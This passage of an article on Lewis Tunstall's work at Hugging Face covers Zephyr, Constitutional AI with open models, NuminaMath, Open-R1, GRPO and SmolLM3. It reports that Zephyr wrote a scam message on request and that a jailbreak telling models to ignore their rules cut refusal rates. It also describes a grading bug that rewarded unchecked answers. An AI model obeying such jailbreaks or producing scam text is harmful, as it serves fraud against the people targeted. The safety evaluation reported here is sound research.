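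Another complaint is that an open recipe should not depend on closed models. OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues and supplied the ratings, so nobody could have made the data from scratch with open tools alone. The base model was not fully open either, since Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Zephyr* page.

According to the paper, human feedback often comes at enormous cost. Nathan Lambert, one of its authors, later described other difficulties in Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*. Hugging Face had bought preference data from several companies and meant to publish it, but legal discussions slowed or stopped the releases. He compared this to buying a sandwich and then having the shop tell you whether you may eat it. GPT-4's ratings avoided this problem because they were already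 public.

The most serious objection concerns safety. The team trained Zephyr to be helpful and made no attempt to stop it from giving harmful answers. According to the model card, they removed some of the caution already in the datasets because this raised the MT-Bench score. They also warned there that the model was likely to produce "problematic text" on request. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer. In the paper, the team called safety an important subject for future work and said that suitable synthetic data is harder to put together.

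Lambert admitted more bluntly that the team, which had "harmless" in its name, "did not reckon deeply" with putting capabilities before safety, even at a company known for its interest in ethics. For its trial releases, the team had adjusted the user interface to make clear that the model could and would produce harmful text, but he was not sure that this was enough. He thought the decision to put capabilities first reflected open-source developers' desire at the time to reproduce ChatGPT as soon as possible.

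### The Alignment Handbook and constitutional AI

On 10 November 2023 the team released the code for Zephyr as part of Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, with Tunstall as first author. The handbook is mostly software. It has general scripts for training and testing chat models, and a "recipe" for each model, a single file listing every setting used in a training run. A user can reproduce Zephyr by running the script with its recipe, or change a few lines of the recipe to train on different data. The handbook also supports training only a few added parameters, as in T-Few, to reduce the computation needed.

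The team saw a need for this because there was little public guidance on how to train on preferences, what data to collect or what to measure. On the same day it released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 instructions and answers written entirely by skilled human annotators. The release partly addressed the complaint about closed models, though No Robots contains examples to imitate and no preference data.

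Hugging Face published its work on harmlessness three months later, in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). Shengyi Huang is the first of its seven authors and Tunstall the second. Constitutional AI is a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. It needs no human ratings, so it suited the team, which had struggled to buy them.

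The team gave Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model with few safeguards, about 42,600 prompts that Anthropic had collected to provoke bad answers. The model answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a principle, and wrote a revision. The team used half the revisions as examples for fine-tuning and the other half to make preference pairs for DPO, with the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The model sometimes failed to identify answers that broke the principles, and its revisions tended to open with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", so the team had to show it worked examples.

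They then trained the Mistral 7B base model on this data together with UltraChat, and tested it with ten harmful requests. The new model avoided harmful answers on all ten, while a model trained without the constitutional data did so on five. When the team added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules, the scores fell to five and one. Instructing the second model to refuse harmful requests did not help; its score went from five to four.

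The constitutional data did not seem to make the fine-tuned model less helpful. Adding a modest amount raised its MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, though the researchers suspected that the model had picked up some of Mistral Instruct's general ability.

Ten prompts is a very small test, and they came from the same collection as the training prompts. The team called the exercise "vibes based". MT-Bench would also be unlikely to reveal whether the model had started refusing reasonable requests. DPO made no difference to the safety scores, which were the same after fine-tuning alone. Still, a change from five to ten is unlikely to be luck, and the experiment showed that a small team could add basic safeguards to an open model cheaply.

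It also showed that the principles can set a model's tone. The team rewrote two of them to ask for sarcasm, in imitation of xAI's chatbot Grok, and the resulting model mocked people who asked for help with crimes. With DPO, it resisted the jailbreak nine times out of ten, more often than the polite version did. But the team found it too snarky and recommended the milder one trained without DPO.

Others have since used the recipe. Moodley and Kapros (2025) used it in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, a one-month course project on the effects of changing the constitution. *Contextual Constitutional AI* uses the recipe's method for building preference pairs.

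### Views on AI risk

Tunstall has said little in public about the dangers of AI, and most of it comes from the end of the 2023 podcast. When the host said he was no doomsayer and guessed that Tunstall wasn't either, Tunstall joked that his "P doom", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, was really high. He then said he moved back and forth around the middle, which he attributed partly to living in Switzerland.

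He took misuse seriously because of a chemist he had met at the Applied Machine Learning Days that year. OpenAI had asked the chemist to look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 before its release. The model was not very good and left out many steps. But Tunstall was struck that it could respond to someone's results with advice, as an expert would, which a search engine cannot do. He thought the danger would depend on how much models improved in the natural sciences.

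He also worried about harm that no one intends. He said social media recommendation algorithms had been a kind of AI experiment on society, with unintended effects on democracy. He thought language models might become just as embedded and cause harm through "the complex mechanics of interacting systems", which is very hard to predict. He had raised a similar worry with Muller in 2022, about a rogue stock-market agent. He could see the case for developing AI as fast as possible, but called effective accelerationism, the movement that advocates this, "too extreme for me". He also thought engineers like himself would probably be among the first to have their work automated.

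He does not appear to have made a later statement on the subject. The posts on his Hugging Face profile are about training methods, and he said in 2023 that he was not very active on Twitter or LinkedIn because he found them distracting. His remarks are three years old, and his views may have changed since then because AI has changed so much.

### Preference training in 2026

Zephyr is long out of date, but much of its recipe is still in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes distilling training data from closed models as common practice among developers of open ones. In the 2026 documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, DPO is one of the standard methods, while PPO, on which the team had run thousands of experiments, is labeled "experimental". So are most of DPO's later rivals, including ORPO, which Hugging Face used in 2024 to train a much larger Zephyr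 with 141 billion parameters.

Tunstall's team kept using preference training, including for its 2025 model SmolLM3, but as one stage among several. Reinforcement learning has also returned in a different form. The documentation's list of methods now begins with GRPO, an algorithm that became popular for training models to reason. Tunstall turned to reasoning next.

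## Reasoning models and fully open training, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, a few months after Zephyr, Tunstall and Edward Beeching joined Numina, a group set up to build open AI for mathematics. They aimed to win the first Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, which Alex Gerko and the trading firm XTX Markets had started. The competition offers $5 million for a model that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and smaller prizes for progress toward that goal.

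The first prize was a Kaggle contest with problems about as hard as those in the early rounds of olympiad selection for American high-school students, all with whole-number answers. Entrants could use only models whose weights (trained parameters) were already public, and each submission had nine hours to solve 50 problems on one or two old graphics processors.

### NuminaMath

Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* describes how the team twice fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, a base model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on mathematics. The first round used several hundred thousand problems with step-by-step solutions in ordinary language. The second used about 60,000 problems whose solutions alternate between reasoning, short Python programs and the output of those programs. GPT-4 wrote these solutions, so the recipe still depended on a closed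 model, as Zephyr's had. But this time the team could check GPT-4's work, and it threw out any solution whose final answer was wrong.

Python made a large difference. After the first round, the team's best score on the public practice problems was 8 out of 50. A version that wrote one program per problem got 16. The final model could write a program and use the result to write another. On MATH, a standard benchmark, it solved 68.2 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 56.3 percent for the first-round model.

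In the contest, the model began 48 separate solutions to each problem. Whenever a solution completed a program, the system ran it and added the output or error message to the text, and the model continued from there, for up to four rounds. The system then chose the most common final answer, because correct solutions all give the same number while wrong ones tend to differ from each other.

NuminaMath solved 29 of the 50 hidden problems that decided the first AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize. Team Numina finished first of 1,161 teams and won $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. The focus of AI work in mathematics has since shifted from contest problems to famous open problems.

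The team had tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for writing code and for correct answers. The reward curves looked promising, but the model barely improved, and every run was slow because the model had to generate so much text. The team gave up on the idea, but six months after the prize, DeepSeek showed that it could work.

### What DeepSeek released and what it withheld

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, however hard the question. In his May 2025 talk *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, Tunstall illustrated this by asking what 17 + 8 is and whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A model that answers each question in one word does about the same amount of computation for both. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a hard question can get more computation. OpenAI's o1 was the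 first reasoning model, and OpenAI kept its recipe secret.

DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, in January 2025, with open weights and a detailed report. The report described two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model learned to break problems into steps and check its own results, but its answers were often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of carefully written examples, then applied reinforcement learning and filtering. DeepSeek also used R1 to generate 600,000 worked solutions, known as reasoning traces, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them.

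It did not publish its training code or any of its training data, including the traces. In his talk, Tunstall described this as the difference between open weights and open source. Anyone can run or fine-tune a model with open weights, but without the data and code they can't repeat the training or check whether the data included test questions.

About a week after R1 came out, Hugging Face started a project to fill the gaps. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* announced a plan in three steps:

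1. Recreate the small distilled models, using new traces from R1.
2. Reproduce the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero.
3. Take a base model through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to a finished reasoner.

Hugging Face noted in its first progress report that the press was very interested and that Tunstall appeared live on CNN that week. The project's citation names only the company, so Tunstall's contribution is visible mainly in the talk and in experiments he posted under his username.

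### Recreating the distilled models

The project began with mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Using 512 H100 graphics processors, the team had R1 write at least two solutions to each of 400,000 problems from a new version of Numina's dataset. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, and a Llama model rechecked some of the rejected solutions. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, contains 220,000 problems, each with at least one correct R1 solution.

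Hugging Face reported in February that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this data matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The two models scored about the same on two of the three tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American contest, the new model scored 36.7 percent to DeepSeek's 43.3, a difference of two problems. DeepSeek had reported 55.5 percent for its model on that test. With only 30 problems, scores vary a lot between runs, and the team later averaged 64 attempts at each problem.

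In a later experiment, the team trained models on traces with and without filtering for correct answers. The strictest filter gave a clear lead early on (72 percent against 61 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark), but the gap shrank as training continued, even though the unfiltered set contained many wrong solutions.

Programming was harder to check. CodeForces, a competition website, displays only its shorter test cases, so public datasets lacked the longer ones. The team chose seven problems on which R1's programs passed every public test and submitted those programs to the site, where they all failed. The team therefore used the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics for evaluation, because it publishes its full tests.

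The team also fine-tuned two OlympicCoder models on R1's solutions to CodeForces problems. Hugging Face found that the larger, 32-billion-parameter model outscored R1 under the olympiad's limit of 50 submissions per problem. No model reached the bronze medal threshold, though o1 came close. The rule for choosing submissions favored longer answers, which may have disadvantaged non-reasoning models, but this does not obviously explain R1's lower score, since R1 is a reasoning model.

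OlympicCoder reasoned at length about programming, but when asked what 1 + 1 was, it answered at once and added a needless Python function. When the developers began its reply with the marker that opens a reasoning passage, it reasoned first, including about whether the question might refer to binary numbers.

In May 2025 the team combined 350,000 checked reasoning traces from mathematics, programming and science into a dataset called Mixture-of-Thoughts, and used it to train OpenR1-Distill-7B. The scores below are percentages from Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, and the team measured both models itself.

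| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The deficit on MATH-500 is probably real, while the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The model is a good copy of DeepSeek's small model, and anyone can download the data and settings to make it again. Because it learned to reason by imitating R1, it is no evidence that the team could have made R1 itself.

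### How GRPO works

Training a model like R1 requires reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes it as the most common choice for training open reasoning models. The reward usually comes from a rule, such as whether the final answer is correct, instead of from a reward model trained on human preferences.

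PPO, the older method, trains an extra network to estimate how well the model ought to do, so that it can tell whether an answer was better or worse than expected. GRPO does without that network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only the first attempt had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The advantages would be about +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, so a correct attempt gets more weight when it is rare. If all four attempts get the same score, every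 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

As in PPO, a limit keeps each update small. With the usual setting of 0.2, the training objective stops rising once a piece of text is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it. Most versions also include RLHF's penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

### Where Open R1 stopped

Hugging Face added GRPO to TRL soon after the project began, and Tunstall tried it on the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. Writing as lewtun (2025) in *Applying GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with LIMO*, he reported gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024 and GPQA with some settings. One reader thought the AIME result looked more like a spike than a steady improvement. Tunstall also proposed training smaller models to imitate R1 before using GRPO "to squeeze out additional performance", because DeepSeek had found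 that this kind of distillation worked better for them than pure reinforcement learning.

At the end of March he began a harder experiment, starting from a base model. In his second log, *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (lewtun, 2025), he aimed to match or beat a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. His trials used a 7-billion-parameter model, and almost at once he found a serious bug. When the grading program could not read a reference answer, even one as plain as "6", it gave full marks to whatever the model had written.

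Training was still unstable after that fix. Partway through, the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit. One answer, to a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, began in an orderly way, then turned into an endless string of hyphenated words. Leaving unfinished answers out of the training signal helped, as did removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The second result surprised Tunstall, who had expected the penalty to keep the answers under control.

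Then the rewards kept rising while the test scores rose and fell back. Tunstall suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Results improved when he removed the easier problems, since GRPO learns little from problems the model nearly always solves. On 11 April, a dataset of competition problems looked better still, with rewards and test scores rising together.

In March, Hugging Face had written that the main pieces were in place to complete steps 1 and 2. Tunstall's slides of 7 May mark step 3 as work in progress. The last news item in the project's code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), is dated 26 May 2025 and announces that step 1 is complete. There is no such announcement for steps 2 and 3. The reinforcement learning work produced software, datasets and useful notes, but apparently no model that met Tunstall's goal. The full pipeline remained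 unfinished, so the project did not achieve the "fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1" that the repository describes.

StepFun's *Open-Reasoner-Zero* showed that the goal was attainable. It beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which started from the same base model, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the training steps.

### SmolLM3

In July 2025 Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a model with a much more complete recipe. It has 3 billion parameters, works in six languages, and can either reason before answering or answer directly. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) covers the whole process, starting with the first training run on 11.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which took 24 days on 384 H100 processors. Tunstall is fifth of its 23 authors, but the text does not specify each author's contribution.

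After that run and some training on longer documents, the team taught the model to reason in a stage they call mid-training. The model made four passes through 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, many written by R1, that did not focus on any one subject. The team then did ordinary fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens of direct answers and 0.8 billion tokens of answers with reasoning. Some kinds of conversation had no public reasoning traces, so the team generated them with Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model.

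The third stage was preference training with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that the team found more stable. For the reasoning mode, the team used answers from Qwen3-32B as the chosen ones and answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, as the rejected ones. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which is presumably true most of the time. This avoided the cost of having GPT-4 rate every answer, as had been done for Zephyr.

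By this point the model had become worse at handling long documents. The team traced the problem to mid-training, and the preference data, limited to 24,000 tokens per example, had not helped. They fixed it without more training by averaging model parameters, giving 90% of the weight to a blend of versions from the preference stage and 10% to an earlier version that handled long texts well. This restored the base model's score on a long-document benchmark.

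Reasoning raised SmolLM3's score on the AIME 2025 problems from 9.3 to 36.7 percent, on LiveCodeBench from 15.2 to 30.0, and on GPQA Diamond from 35.7 to 41.7. SmolLM3 beat non-reasoning models of its size, though Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model generally scored higher both with and without reasoning. The recipe has no reinforcement learning stage, which the team presented as an advantage because complicated reinforcement learning and private data had made other reasoning models hard to reproduce.

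The complaint that Zephyr's data came from closed models applies less strongly to SmolLM3, because anyone can download R1 and Qwen3-32B and generate similar data. But DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so part of what SmolLM3 learned still comes from a source that nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect.

### Reuse by others

Shamane Siri of Pluralis, an AI company, tried to follow SmolLM3's post-training recipe on one machine with eight A100 processors. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri took Meta's Llama 3.2 base model with 1 billion parameters (the size used in the experiments, although the introduction gives 3 billion) through the same stages, using the datasets Hugging Face had released, and then added reinforcement learning. The work took one researcher a matter of weeks.

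On GSM8K, the school mathematics test on which Zephyr had scored 13 percent, the base model solved about 2 percent of problems. Mid-training raised this to about 34 percent, fine-tuning and preference training added only a few points more, and reinforcement learning then took it to 72 percent. For this last stage, Siri used a mathematics dataset from the unfinished part of Open R1, which Tunstall had been working with in April 2025, according to his log.

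Not everything carried over. Preference training needs a second copy of the model in memory, so Siri had to drop the long examples to make room. Afterwards the model's score on GPQA Diamond in reasoning mode fell from 27 to 21 percent, though each question has four options, so a model this small was close to guessing both before and after. Siri also chose ByteDance's VeRL library over TRL for reinforcement learning because of VeRL's stability and support. Still, the final model followed instructions more exactly than Meta's own assistant version, scoring about 57 percent on a strict test against 47. This is a single case, but it is fairly convincing because Siri had far less hardware than Hugging Face and used a different base model.

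### What papers leave out

Siri spent much of the reinforcement learning stage adjusting settings to make the training fit in memory, the kind of work that published results rarely mention. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to training language models, opens with this problem, noting that research reports make every decision look obvious because they describe what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection".

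Tunstall made the same argument, in nearly the same words, in a lecture at CERN on 20 August 2026, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* (Tunstall, 2026). In the abstract, he lists what the reports omit: debugging at 2 a.m., sudden jumps in the loss, and a subtle bug in how a model was split across processors, which spoiled a run for days without being noticed. He adds that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

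The claim about most decisions is hard to check because the evidence is by definition unpublished, but his own record supports the general point. His first April runs looked successful from the reward curves alone, but the grading program was giving full marks for answers it had not checked. People outside Hugging Face know about that bug because he wrote it down the same day. The NuminaMath team also published a list of ideas that had failed, including reinforcement learning.

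According to the biography on the lecture's page, Tunstall heads post-training at Hugging Face, with the title of senior research scientist, and works on "fully open models, datasets, and training recipes".
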